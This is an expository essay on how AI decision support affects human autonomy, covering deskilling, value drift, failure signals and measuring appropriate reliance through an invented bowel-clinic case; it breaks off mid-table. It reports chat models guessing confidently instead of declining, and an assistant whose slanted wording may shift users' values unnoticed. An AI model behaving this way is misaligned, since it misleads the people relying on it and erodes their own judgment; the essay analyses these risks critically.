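# Preserving Human Autonomy in AI Decision Support

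## What autonomy is and how AI advice can reduce it

Personal autonomy, or self-government, is the extent to which a person decides and acts by their own values. Immanuel Kant based moral obligation on autonomy, which is also central to John Stuart Mill's liberalism. In medicine, respect for autonomy is the reason patients must give informed consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) covers this history and considerable dispute about what the word means.

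Decision support is AI output that a person uses to make their own decision. It can arrive as a single alert, such as a hospital software warning about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It can run continuously, as in a car that does most of the driving while a person watches for faults. It can also build up over months, as when a large language model (the kind of AI behind chat assistants) writes first drafts and a person reviews them. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) starts from these examples and examines how such help affects a person's ability to govern themselves.

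### Competence and authenticity

Most accounts of autonomy include two conditions, competence and authenticity. Competence is the capacity to govern oneself by reasoning, planning, controlling one's impulses and understanding a situation well enough to act on what one cares about. Authenticity requires that the values behind the action are the person's own and did not come from manipulation or some other distorting influence.

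Either condition can fail while the other holds. Suppose an investor wants no part in the arms trade, a conviction she has held and thought about for decades, but buys a fund full of weapons makers because she cannot understand its prospectus. She lacks the skill to act on her values. *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) describes a case of the opposite failure, in which an employee is so useful in their present job that the employer keeps promoting others to management. Over time the employee comes to think that management posts are unattractive. The employee may reason and work as well as anyone, but the preference formed because they were repeatedly passed over for promotion.

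Skilled competence is the ability to make informed judgments within a domain, including knowing when one may be wrong. Recognizing possible errors depends on metacognition, the monitoring and controlling of one's own thinking. Someone adding up a restaurant bill may sense that the total is off (monitoring) and add it again (control). Buijsman and colleagues think that writers on autonomy have paid too little attention to metacognition. They argue that people who are confident but wrong cannot tell whether their decisions serve their own aims, however much they know about the subject.

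The corresponding idea for authenticity is authentic value-formation, which means coming to hold values and preferences in a way that leaves them one's own. People change their values for many ordinary reasons, so a change alone does not show whether the new values are their own. Philosophers disagree about what separates good changes from bad ones.

### In which field, when, and whose

Global autonomy is a person's overall level of autonomy across the parts of their life. Domain-specific autonomy is autonomy within one field of skill or activity, such as diagnosis or driving. A person can have much of one and little of the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of addicted smokers, who generally run their own lives but can't control their smoking. Rubel and colleagues describe the reverse case. Bari lives in an isolated community that expects her to cook, care for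 relatives and obey her husband. She has considerable freedom in how she does these things but little choice about whether to do them.

In a chapter of Veltman and Piper's *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender* (2014), the philosopher Catriona Mackenzie describes programmatic autonomy, a level between single choices and whole lives that covers a domain such as work, money or family. Domain-specific autonomy belongs at this level, which keeps the claim about AI fairly modest. AI advice might weaken a radiologist's self-government in reading scans without affecting it in her politics or her marriage. The claim doesn't imply that she has dropped below the minimal level of autonomy that most adults have and that protects them from other people running their lives. Some domain losses may not even be bad, so whether a loss matters is a separate question from whether it occurs. Buijsman and colleagues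 mention a programmer who loses some ability to code alone but produces better code with an assistant.

An AI system can reduce a person's control immediately or weaken their skills over time. If a car loses track of the lane markings without warning the driver, she has less control at that moment, however well she drives. Switching the system off fixes this at once. But a driver who has let the car steer for five years may have become a worse driver, and switching the system off will not restore any skill she has lost.

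AI advice can affect the autonomy of the person making a decision or of the people the decision is about. Much of the ethical writing on algorithms concerns the second group. In 2007 Washington, DC set out to improve its public schools with an algorithm called IMPACT, which scored teachers. The schools fired teachers with scores in roughly the bottom 2 percent in 2010 and the bottom 5 percent in 2011. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Respecting Persons, What We Owe Them*, argue that firing a teacher on this basis is wrong if the teacher could not reasonably endorse the system behind it. That complaint would stand even if every official who used the scores understood them fully and acted on their own values. Conversely, an official could lose control of their own decisions even if every teacher got a fair result. Buijsman and colleagues study this loss of autonomy in decision-makers.

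### A bowel clinic with two AI tools

An invented case helps keep these distinctions clear. A bowel clinic performs colonoscopies, in which a doctor guides a small camera through a patient's large bowel. The clinic's first AI tool analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that may be a polyp, a growth on the bowel lining that sometimes turns into cancer. The doctor decides whether the box marks a real polyp, whether to remove it and where to look next. The absence of a box is also a kind of advice, since the doctor may take it to mean there is nothing to find.

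The second tool is a chat assistant that doctors and patients use when the medical facts leave a choice open. Suppose a man of 81 has a bowel tumour. An operation would probably give him more time, but the recovery would be hard and he might need a permanent bag on his abdomen to collect waste. Without the operation he would probably die sooner but spend more of his remaining time at home and feeling well. The assistant lists the options, answers questions and drafts a summary of the considerations on each side, but its wording may favour one option.

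The polyp case mainly tests competence, because a growth is either there or not, and a laboratory can examine the tissue afterwards. The chat assistant case mainly tests values, because no laboratory test can determine how much an extra year should count against a good six months. Each case involves some of both, since deciding how small a growth is worth removing involves values, and the man needs some competence to follow survival figures. The doctor makes the decision when using the polyp tool, but in the chat assistant case the person affected also takes part, because the patient must accept or refuse the operation.

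Two of the clinic's doctors will respond differently to the polyp tool. One learned colonoscopy years before it arrived, and the other is a trainee who has never worked without it.

### Three risks and four remedies

Buijsman and colleagues identify three ways in which decision support can reduce a decision-maker's autonomy within a domain.

One way AI advice can reduce autonomy is by lacking failure signals, which are signs at the time of use that a tool may be going wrong. Damage to a shovel is visible, but an AI system's wrong outputs usually look just like its right ones. In the clinic, for example, a box around a fold of healthy tissue has the same colour and crisp edges as a box around a polyp. Users then have little to go on beyond the system's general record of accuracy. This impairs their metacognition, because they cannot tell when to accept an output and when to stop and think.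 They therefore rely on the system too much or too little, which harms their competence at the moment of use.

Competence can also decline over time through deskilling, the loss of a skill a person already had. Buijsman and colleagues distinguish two forms. In cognitive deskilling, people become less able to find and use the relevant information by themselves. In metacognitive deskilling, they lose confidence in judgments they make without the AI, so they become less willing to reject its advice when they should. A doctor with metacognitive deskilling could still detect polyps as well as before. Buijsman and colleagues also include the case of trainees, who may never gain the skill.

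The remaining risk is to authenticity, and it comes from value shifts, which are changes in what a person considers important or how they rank it. After a year of reading the assistant's summaries, a doctor might give survival more weight against comfort than she used to, without deciding to. Buijsman and colleagues think the problem is that she doesn't notice. Unless she can at least in principle become aware of the shift, she cannot judge whether it fits her practical identity, the central commitments through which she sees the world, deliberates and acts.

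Against these risks they propose four remedies, which would take roughly the following shape in the clinic.

| Remedy | Risk it addresses | In the bowel clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Missing failure signals | A notice appears when the video is unlike the footage in the tool's training data |
| Roles | Missing failure signals and loss of skill | The doctor examines the bowel without seeing the tool's boxes, and the clinic combines both sets of findings |
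| Training | Loss of skill, including skill that learners never gain | Doctors regularly perform examinations with the tool switched off |
| Friction with adaptation | Unnoticed value shifts | The assistant asks the patient what matters to him before it shows any options, and adjusts to his answer |

The last row combines positive friction and adaptation. Positive friction is a deliberate interruption in an interface, meant to prompt reflection. Adaptation means the system adjusts to the user's values, so that the user's values do not drift towards the system's.

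All four involve changes beyond the AI model itself, to the screen, the division of labour or the staff timetable. Much of this is still only a proposal. Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that evidence for the warnings is lacking and that it is unclear how well friction supports reflection.

### What the framework leaves out

Buijsman and colleagues explain in a footnote that they treat self-governance as a core that different theories of autonomy share. They do not claim that it covers all of autonomy, and much does lie outside it.

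Mackenzie, in her chapter in Veltman and Piper, divides autonomy into three dimensions. Self-governance includes the familiar pair of competence and authenticity. Self-determination means having the freedom and the real opportunities to make choices that matter and carry them out. Self-authorization means regarding oneself as entitled to run one's own life and to answer for one's own reasons. In *Relational autonomy*, Mackenzie (2021) restated the scheme and stressed that the dimensions are distinct but affect one another. The 2025 framework fits almost entirely inside self-governance. Suppose the clinic's trainee is confident, and correct, that a box is wrong, but still removes the tissue because she does not think it is her place to overrule the machine. Her judgment and values are sound, but she lacks a sense of her own authority, which a warning on the screen would not give her.

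Other philosophers put more weight on power. Rubel and colleagues draw on Marina Oshana's example of a wife who has thought about her life, finds it fulfilling and chooses to defer to her husband in everything that matters. She meets the conditions of competence and authenticity, but Oshana denies that she is autonomous, because she has no actual power over the important parts of her life. Rubel and colleagues do not fully agree with Oshana, but they adopt her demand for substantive independence, which includes being able to pursue values different from those of more powerful people without risking reprisal. Domination is exposure to someone else's arbitrary power, and it can exist even when nobody uses that power. They illustrate this with New York City's stop-and-frisk programme, under which police stopped people on the street more than 4.4 million times from 2004 through 2012. A single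 stop did a person little harm, but living where an officer could stop them again on a whim did much more.

A medical example is NarxCare, a system that predicts whether a patient who asks for opioids may be addicted. Doctors who prescribe more than it advises are labelled overprescribers and risk losing their licence or even being prosecuted. Buijsman and colleagues call this a harm to the doctors' autonomy, but they treat it as a closing note on how to assign roles, outside their list of three risks. For Rubel and colleagues, the case would be central, because even a doctor with excellent judgment and settled values would lose autonomy as soon as the threat of these penalties existed, whether or not anyone carried it out.

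Under such a view, testing the screen and the doctors' skill would no longer be enough to assess the bowel clinic. An assessor would also have to read the disciplinary rules, ask who sees the record of overrides, and find out whether a doctor may refuse to use the tool. *Safeguarding Autonomy* (Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona, 2025) distinguishes passive over-reliance, which comes from overconfidence in a system or from weariness, from forced over-reliance, which occurs when people must rely on a system to keep their place in an institution. Better warnings might help with the passive kind, but they do nothing for a doctor who already knows the tool is wrong and would risk their position by acting on that knowledge. *Designing Artificial Intelligence for Autonomy* (Alfrink, 2025) objects that work on autonomy and AI focuses too much on individuals. It calls for mechanisms for human override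 and for support for collective autonomy, which in the clinic might mean giving staff and patients a say in which tools it buys.

The narrower framework has a serious argument in its favour. If autonomy requires particular social conditions, then people who freely choose to live under someone else's authority cannot count as autonomous, and the concept starts to favour some ways of life over others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this loss of neutrality as the main worry about social conditions. Mackenzie shares part of this worry. She thinks Oshana's position is too strong because people under severe constraint can still have plans and commitments that are plainly theirs, so she treats self-determination as a separate dimension. One could also say that the threatened doctor lacks freedom, without making any claim about her autonomy. For someone buying a system, whether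 the problem is called a loss of freedom or of autonomy matters less than whether anybody checks for the threat, and a buyer using a checklist drawn only from the three risks could miss it.

In *Taking the Measure of Autonomy*, Killmister (2018) also divides autonomy into several dimensions, but without adding social conditions. Her dimensions concern a person's own commitments: whether their values, beliefs and goals cohere (self-definition), whether they carry out what they have decided (self-realisation), whether these two match (self-unification), and how far they take on commitments at all (self-constitution). Her theory would change what the framework itself counts as a loss of autonomy. Mitchell-Yellin explains in a review of the book that failing to do what one intends because of a false belief counts as a shortfall in self-realisation. So a doctor who means to remove every polyp,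 but misses one because she trusted an empty screen, has fallen short on that occasion. Buijsman and colleagues instead locate the loss in her ongoing inability to tell good outputs from bad, which is present even when the tool makes no mistakes.

The risk to values would change more. Killmister refuses to make autonomy depend on how people acquired their values, because she thinks that would also condemn much of early childhood education. A priority on survival that a doctor absorbed from the chat assistant would then not damage her self-definition, provided it cohered with her other values. Mitchell-Yellin finds this too permissive and suggests adding that valuing something takes time, because it consists partly in caring about it steadily as one's judgments about it develop. A leaning the doctor picked up last week would not yet be one of her values, but it could become one after she had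 acted on it and thought about it for some years.

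## Deciding which skills and choices need protection

Anyone who wants to protect autonomy in a domain first has to define the domain and decide which losses in it would matter. For example, it would not matter if a programmer coded less well alone but better with an assistant. Buijsman and colleagues point out that people often depend on a tool for one task to gain more control over the larger aims that the task serves. They worry much more about people losing control of their decisions and values than about people losing the ability to do mental arithmetic.

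But "better with the tool than before" is too easy a standard for buyers to use. A good enough assistant would meet it for almost any skill, including skills people need when the assistant is wrong.

### From calculators and GPS to a test

Buijsman and colleagues think that calculators have made people worse at mental arithmetic, but that this rarely matters once people have learned it. Calculators almost never fail, and serious errors are easy to spot, so even people in high-risk jobs don't have to practise sums without one. AI systems are less reliable and their errors are harder to spot, so they conclude that people who share high-risk tasks with AI do need to practise without it. *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2025) also treats the calculator as neutral for someone who has mastered arithmetic, since it gives quick, verifiable answers. The harm may be even smaller, since Margondai,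 Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills.

Arithmetic also gives people a general feel for numbers, which they keep using long after they stop adding by hand. Coding has a similar role, according to Buijsman and colleagues. Writing programs teaches people how programs work, and they need that knowledge to judge the quality of code, find faults and think of new features. This complicates the programmer's choice to write less code. She can do so safely only while she can still judge code, and she may lose that ability if she stops writing it. *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026) describes how automation removes the routine practice that builds the judgment people need to supervise a machine.

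*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with the AI assistant Claude, argues that losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to perceive the world accurately, to sense what matters to them, or to act on their values. On this view, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS has lost a skill without losing any power. The example assumes that GPS works, and a naval officer whose satellite signal an enemy can jam may need the stars to find out where she is.

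Neither paper sets out a checklist, but together their comparisons suggest six questions:

- How reliable is the tool in the conditions where this person will use it?
- Can the person see its failures when they happen?
- Will the person ever have to act without it?
- Do other skills rest on this one?
- Does checking the tool require the skill?
- Does the person need the skill to perceive their situation, work out what matters to them or act on it?

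A bad answer to any one of these questions is a reason to protect the skill, and the reason is stronger when a mistake could do more harm. How often a tool fails and how noticeable its failures are have to be judged together, because a tool that often fails in obvious ways may be safer than one that fails once a month without anyone noticing.

The philosopher John Danaher, in *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants* (2018), proposed a more permissive rule for personal life. He advises against AI help only when the task is valuable in itself, the loss of ability is likely to spread, and the practical benefits are slight. Danaher lets his bank's software track his spending. He expects this has made him worse at tracking it himself, but he doesn't mind, because he found the task boring and now saves more. He also thinks practising for a day when the tool is unavailable can waste effort, because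 total disconnection is rare. That is reasonable for a household budget, but much less so for a doctor who works at two hospitals, only one of which has the tool.

### Five cases

The table applies the questions to five activities, including both of the bowel clinic's tools.

| Activity | Reliability and visible failures | Acting without the tool | What rests on the skill | Link to values | What to protect |
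|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental arithmetic | Very reliable; large errors stand out | Sometimes, usually at low stakes | A feel for numbers | Slight | Learning it once; later decline is acceptable |
| Coding | Often good, but faulty code can look right | Depends on the job | Judging code and finding faults | Slight, unless the person cares about the craft | Enough practice to judge code |
| Polyp detection | A missed polyp leaves an ordinary-looking screen | Yes, if the tool is off or absent | Checking the boxes and searching where there are none | Slight | Detection without the tool |
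| Drafting a condolence letter | Fluent, but only the sender can tell whether it is sincere | Yes, on meeting the bereaved | Finding words for someone else's grief | Strong | Deciding what to say |
| Choosing a treatment | Facts are checkable; slanted wording is hard to see | Sometimes | Understanding one's own priorities | Very strong | Weighing the outcomes |

In several rows, only part of the activity needs protection. A programmer can hand over routine coding and still make the judgments. Rousse and Scapini describe expertise as moving towards this kind of work, in which people direct machines whose abilities exceed their own, supply the judgment and take responsibility for the result.

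The condolence letter is harder to divide. Danaher discusses Evan Selinger's objection to apps that send affectionate messages automatically. Selinger argues that some messages matter because the sender is thinking of the other person at that moment, and automation removes this. Danaher replies that a message scheduled in advance can still be sincere, and that the objection applies only where conscious attention is the main point. A letter to a widow seems to be such a case. Sharma and colleagues found people who regretted sending messages drafted by Claude, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Still, a neighbour who knows what he wants to say but struggles to phrase it could use an assistant without losing anything important.

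The treatment choice differs from the others because a patient may face it only once. The 81-year-old man has no practised skill that could fade, so the clinic has to protect the choice itself. His doctor discusses such choices with patients every week, and that skill could fade.

### Whether domains can be separated

The test is simplest if a loss stays in the domain where it occurs. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to expect this. Cash and colleagues distinguish learned skills, such as flying a plane, from the basic abilities that all skills draw on, such as attention and working memory. Skills grow with practice and fade without it, but basic abilities are hard to change. People who train on a memory or attention task mostly get better at that task alone. If the effects of training spread so little, the effects of disuse may spread little too.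 This inference is only suggestive, and Cash and colleagues say that schooling may modestly change basic abilities. They also leave open what effect decades of AI use, or use in early childhood, would have.

Metacognition is a difficult case because Buijsman and colleagues make it central to competence, but Cash and colleagues list AI's effect on it among the open questions. If people have one general habit of noticing doubt, someone who stops checking in a trivial domain might check less in an important one. Buijsman and colleagues cite a study by Gerlich that links AI use to weaker critical thinking, which would be a loss across domains. But as Margondai and colleagues note, Gerlich's analyses were correlational, so the link may exist because people who think less critically use AI more.

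Domains also overlap. The man with the tumour needs a feel for numbers to understand his survival figures, so a skill that seems minor when a calculator is available becomes important in the clinic. An assessor who defines the domain by what the tool does ("polyp detection") could easily miss such links. It seems safer to start from the decisions a person has to make and list what each one requires.

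People can also lose a skill without intending to, even when each decision to delegate is justified. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) warns that people may always delegate the same narrow task first, because doing so frees the most attention for harder judgments. The paper offers no sure remedy beyond people reflecting on how their own capacities are changing.

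Another weakness of the programmer's bargain is that it assumes she knows her goals. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) argues that people often make large choices before their goals have settled. Its example is a student who picks computer science because AI seems to make the training valuable, while AI is also reorganising the junior jobs it leads to. The student can't know which parts of programming she will need in fifteen years, so she has reason to keep more of them than an experienced programmer would.

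*The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026) proposes protecting the skills that make up autonomy itself, a rule that depends less on predicting what people will need. These skills are general capacities for making informed decisions over a lifetime, capacities for democratic decision-making, and capacities that AI cannot simulate, such as moral thinking. Its arguments include a right to an open future and the possibility that an electromagnetic pulse could knock out electronic devices. The rule suits schools better than hospitals, since none of these categories covers polyp detection. Protecting a skill because AI can't simulate it is also risky, since that reason would no longer apply if AI learned to simulate it.

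### Who draws the line

Workers know best which tasks they value. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) suggests that they ask which parts of their work make it meaningful and which skills might fade. One participant in the study wanted AI to take over the draining work first. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) classified 1,535 responses from software developers by the most AI autonomy they would accept for a task. In most responses, developers accepted work produced by AI but kept the decisions for themselves. For design and work with people, most wanted only suggestions, and their reasons included concerns about AI's judgment, empathy and accountability.

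A worker's preference can't decide whether to keep a skill when losing it would harm other people. A doctor can't give up the skill of finding polyps just because the search is tedious. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, requires them to exercise professional judgment and work within their competence, as Queen Mary University of London's *The great deskilling dilemma* explains. Health Education England's *The risk of deskilling* advises health services to consider the risk when they deploy AI. Employers benefit from faster work now, while workers carry any loss of skill into their next job. That is a good reason not to leave the decision to the employer alone, particularly as 77 percent of physicians and 70 percent of nurses in a US survey reported by Scientific American worried about losing skills.

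It may also be enough for some people in a group to keep a skill. In *The Age of De-Skilling*, Bownds (2025) quotes the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's point that human capability lies in networks as well as in individuals. In the classic example, no single person knows how to make a pencil from scratch. A clinic could keep three doctors fully practised and let the others rely on the polyp tool. That might protect patients, as long as a practised doctor is in the building when the tool fails. It would protect the other doctors' autonomy less, because they would have to trust either the tool or a colleague. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that society's loss of driving skill may be acceptable but its loss of scientific skill is not, because people must be able to evaluate an AI's surprising results.

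### Is a reliable tool part of the person?

One objection to the idea that relying on a tool means losing a skill draws on the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued in 1998 that the mind can extend into the environment. Their character Otto has a failing memory and writes what he needs to know in a notebook. As *Doom Researching* (2026) summarises the argument, a resource can count as part of a person's thinking if it is reliably available, consistently used and well integrated with the brain. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) measures competence by how well a person performs after the tool is withdrawn. A follower of Clark and Chalmers could reply that this is like testing Otto's memory after taking some of it away. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark describes building hybrid thinking systems as part of human nature.

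The objection works well for calculators and helps explain why few people regret losing mental arithmetic. It applies less well to AI advice. One of Clark and Chalmers's conditions is automatic endorsement, meaning that Otto believes what is in his notebook without checking it. Margondai and colleagues point out that people should not accept a language model's output this way, so someone who uses the model well consults it as they would an adviser. That person then needs their own skill, or some other source, to check the output. Margondai and colleagues prefer the idea of "AI extenders", which José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold proposed in 2019. It does not require automatic endorsement, but it comes with warnings about fading abilities, dependency and manipulation through the tool.

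It also matters who controls the tool. Otto wrote his notebook himself, but a company can change an AI assistant overnight. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that once a system supports someone's reasoning, disrupting it requires a justification proportionate to the damage. This argument defends users, but it also implies that someone else has power over part of their competence. Clark himself calls for "extended cognitive hygiene", the critical habits that stop outside help from degrading a person's own thinking. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) also accepts that a tool can be part of the mind, and blames unstructured delegation more than the loss of skill itself. So even if the tool is part of the mind, its user still needs the skill to manage it and some way to replace it.

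### Whether better AI weakens the case

A skill can be worth protecting because it produces better results or because it helps people govern themselves. Better AI mainly weakens the first reason. If a polyp-detection tool became far more accurate than any doctor, a doctor who overruled it would usually make things worse. *A Tool-Invariant Framework* considers the objection that AI will soon be so reliable that "checking is theater". The objection will probably prove right for some skills, as it did for long division.

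A tool can become much more capable without becoming reliable enough to leave unchecked. Margondai and colleagues note that a popular measure of AI progress is the length of the tasks a system can complete with a 50 percent success rate. By one analysis they cite, requiring 80 percent success cuts that length to about a quarter. Buijsman and colleagues note that people struggle to stay attentive when failures are rare. As a tool improves, its users may therefore catch a smaller share of the errors that remain.

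The argument from self-government depends less on accuracy. The philosophers Cheng-hung Tsai and Hsiu-lin Ku ask whether anything would be left to worry about if AI were technically perfect. *Against Moral Deference* (2026) discusses their question, along with Eisikovits and Feldman's fear that people will lose practical wisdom, which Aristotle called *phronesis*. A perfect polyp tool would hardly raise this concern, since it would find the polyps, which is what the doctor wants. But a perfect survival forecast would still leave the 81-year-old man to decide how much an extra year is worth to him.

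Suppose an AI assistant could predict which treatment a patient would choose after long reflection, and arranged it for him. He would get the right treatment without having chosen it. Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by its outcomes: false beliefs, inauthentic value judgments and actions that don't fit a person's values. By that definition he might have lost nothing, although they also hold that people must discover their values for themselves. Buijsman and colleagues count the ability to make informed judgments as part of autonomy, so on their account he would lose autonomy in this domain if he could no longer make the choice himself.

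Still, not all deference is a loss. Danaher observes that people keep some control over whether to defer and can understand why they do. A patient who tells his surgeon "you decide" may be acting on his own values, especially if he can still change his mind. The clinic can therefore review how it protects skill in detecting polyps as the tool improves, but higher accuracy would not be a reason to take the treatment choice away from the patient.

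## Making sure users can tell when the AI is wrong

A doctor who has kept her skill at finding polyps still has to know when to use it. She can't check every stretch of video as if the AI were switched off, because then it would save her no effort. Buijsman and colleagues analyse this problem with the philosopher Martin Heidegger's ideas about how people use tools.

### From fluent use to scrutiny

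Heidegger described a tool in normal use as ready-to-hand. A carpenter who is hammering thinks about the shelf and hardly notices the hammer. If its head works loose, the hammer becomes present-at-hand, which means that the carpenter stops, looks at it and works out what is wrong. A skilled user can do both and knows when to switch. Applied to AI, the argument goes like this:

1. Using a tool skilfully includes switching from fluent use to scrutiny when the tool may be failing.
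2. People switch when something prompts them, such as visible damage, a warning light or a feeling that the result is off.
3. AI outputs often come without any such prompt.
4. So people often accept outputs they should question, or question outputs they should accept.
5. They then can't reliably tell which of their decisions serve their own aims, and to that extent they have lost control of those decisions.

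Step 3 isn't true of every complicated machine. Few radiologists could build an MRI scanner, but they know how its images go wrong. They can see when a patient has stopped holding their breath, and they pause the scan. Pilots memorize what to do when a particular indicator lights up. Buijsman and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 Max as the exception. Its pilots did not know what was failing or how to correct it, and people now regard that as a serious design error.

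Users know some general facts about how AI fails. It is less reliable on inputs unlike its training data, and it can pick up accidental patterns. Some object-recognition systems rely so heavily on colour and texture that they mistake other bright yellow things for bananas. But a doctor can't tell from this alone whether the tool is making that kind of mistake on the video in front of her.

A user might still notice the error without a warning from the tool, for example if she recognises a fold of healthy tissue inside the box it has drawn. So the lack of failure signals does most harm to users who couldn't have done the task well themselves, and to experts on the cases they find hardest.

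Step 5 is easier to dispute. Suppose a doctor knows that a tool is right more often than she is and decides to follow it every time. She can't tell which of her decisions are mistakes, but she chose the policy for her own reasons and can drop it. She has lost control over individual cases, but it seems wrong to say that she has lost control altogether. How much that loss matters depends on whether the errors are spread evenly and how bad each one is. A weather app that is wrong one day in ten does little harm to anyone's autonomy, but a tool that misses one kind of dangerous polyp and never gives any sign of the error defeats the doctor's purpose in adopting her policy.

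### Models that can decline to answer

The argument also depends on the technology. Buijsman and colleagues doubted that stated confidence could serve as a failure signal because of adversarial examples, inputs with tiny changes that lead a system to produce badly wrong outputs with high confidence. Since then, some chat models have become much better at giving the plainest failure signal, an answer of "I don't know".

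The testing company Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses when it can't give the right answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, in which a model may decline to answer. The company's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals.

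The rate varies widely among leading models. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. In late October, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort and 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4 percent.

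Suppose two models each know the answers to 75 of 100 questions. The first answers wrongly on 59 percent of the questions it doesn't know, so it gives about 15 wrong answers and declines 10 times. The user sees 90 answers, of which one in six is wrong, and nothing marks the wrong ones. The second model's rate is 4 percent, so it gives only one wrong answer among 76. Although both models know the same amount, step 3 of the argument is true of the first and nearly false of the second.

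A buyer can't infer a model's guessing rate from its accuracy. GPT-6.2 Astra was the second most accurate model on this test, but LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, had the third-lowest guessing rate, at 8 percent. The rate can also change with the effort setting. Artificial Analysis lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 4 percent with medium effort, well below its rate with high effort. A clinic would therefore have to test the model at the setting its staff will use.

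Good results on this test would not show that users can tell when either of the clinic's tools is wrong. The chat assistant mostly writes summaries, where an error may be one clause in an otherwise accurate paragraph. The polyp tool cannot decline to answer, since it can only draw a box or leave the screen empty.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. To measure it, an assessor needs cases with known answers and must record, for each case, what the user decided alone, what the AI advised, and what the user decided after seeing the advice.

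Suppose the clinic tests a doctor on 100 video clips for which lab tests have established whether there was a polyp. She and the tool are both right on 58 clips. Only the tool is right on 22, only the doctor on 12, and neither on 8. She scores 70 alone, and the tool scores 80. Her score with the tool depends on what she does on the 34 clips where only one of them is right.

| What the doctor does | Follows the tool when only it is right (of 22) | Holds out when only she is right (of 12) | Correct out of 100 |
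|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the tool | 0 | 12 | 70 |
| Follows it blindly | 22 | 0 | 80 |
| Follows it often, rarely holds out | 18 | 4 | 80 |
| Follows it often, usually holds out | 18 | 9 | 85 |
| Discriminates perfectly | 22 | 12 | 92 |

The doctor in the middle row scores 10 points more with the tool than without it. She would have done equally well by copying every output, so the gain isn't evidence of successful teamwork, though a vendor could present it that way. She does have some ability to tell good advice from bad. She goes with the tool in 26 of the 34 disagreements, and choosing those 26 at random would have given her a score of about 78. But this ability gains her only two cases, which isn't enough to do better than copying the tool, because the tool is usually right when they disagree.

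The next doctor follows good advice just as often but rejects bad advice 9 times instead of 4. The two middle columns are the figures to ask a vendor for, because they show where that improvement came from. A total score or a rate of agreement with the AI wouldn't show this.

*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scheme. In a positive consultation, someone drops a wrong first judgment for a correct recommendation. In a negative consultation, someone drops a correct first judgment for an incorrect recommendation. The doctor in the middle row had 18 positive consultations and 8 negative ones.

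This method requires users to commit to an answer before seeing the advice. Many real systems don't ask for this, and it may make people more careful than usual. The method also works only for questions that have a right answer. It could test whether the 81-year-old man's doctor catches a false survival figure in the assistant's summary, but not whether the man was right to refuse the operation.

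### Why a less accurate AI can be more useful

If the doctor could see which outputs were doubtful, she could move towards the bottom row of the table. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) studied how much this helps compared with having a more accurate AI.

A confidence score has two distinct qualities. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy, and metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A tool that is right 80 percent of the time and labels every output "80 percent confident" is perfectly calibrated, but the label doesn't help users decide which outputs to check. Developers can often fix calibration afterwards by rescaling the scores, but improving sensitivity usually requires changing the model or its training.

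The measure of sensitivity is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 if confidence is uninformative and 1 if every right answer has a higher score than every wrong one.

Li and Steyvers model a person who knows how likely she is to be right and what the AI's confidence scores mean. She keeps her own answer when the AI's confidence is below the point at which the two are equally likely to be right, and otherwise takes the AI's answer. Her probability of a correct final decision is then

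$$P = c\,[\theta\,\Phi(r) + (1-\theta)\,\Phi(r+d)] + \theta\,[1-\Phi(r)]$$

$$r = \frac{\operatorname{logit}(c) - \operatorname{logit}(\theta)}{d} - \frac{d}{2}$$

Here *c* is her own accuracy, *θ* is the AI's accuracy, and *d* is the gap between the AI's average confidence when it is right and when it is wrong, measured in standard deviations on a log-odds scale. The logit of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The first term covers the cases where she keeps her own answer, and the second covers the cases where she takes the AI's answer and it is right. The AUC equals Φ(*d*/√2).

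A doctor who is right 70 percent of the time gains almost nothing over copying an AI that is 80 percent accurate but whose confidence scores are poor at separating its right answers from its wrong ones (an AUC of 0.6). The formula gives them a joint accuracy of about 80 percent. With an AI that is only 75 percent accurate but whose scores separate right from wrong answers well (an AUC of 0.9), joint accuracy is about 85 percent. The second AI makes more mistakes, but mostly with low confidence, and in low-confidence cases the doctor uses her own judgment.

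An experiment with 110 people supported this. Participants watched coloured dots fall for three seconds and said which of four colours was the most common. They then saw an AI's answer with a confidence score and could revise their own. Each person did this 100 times with one of five assistants.

| AI's accuracy | AI's sensitivity (AUC) | People's accuracy before advice | After advice |
|---|---|---|---|
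| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
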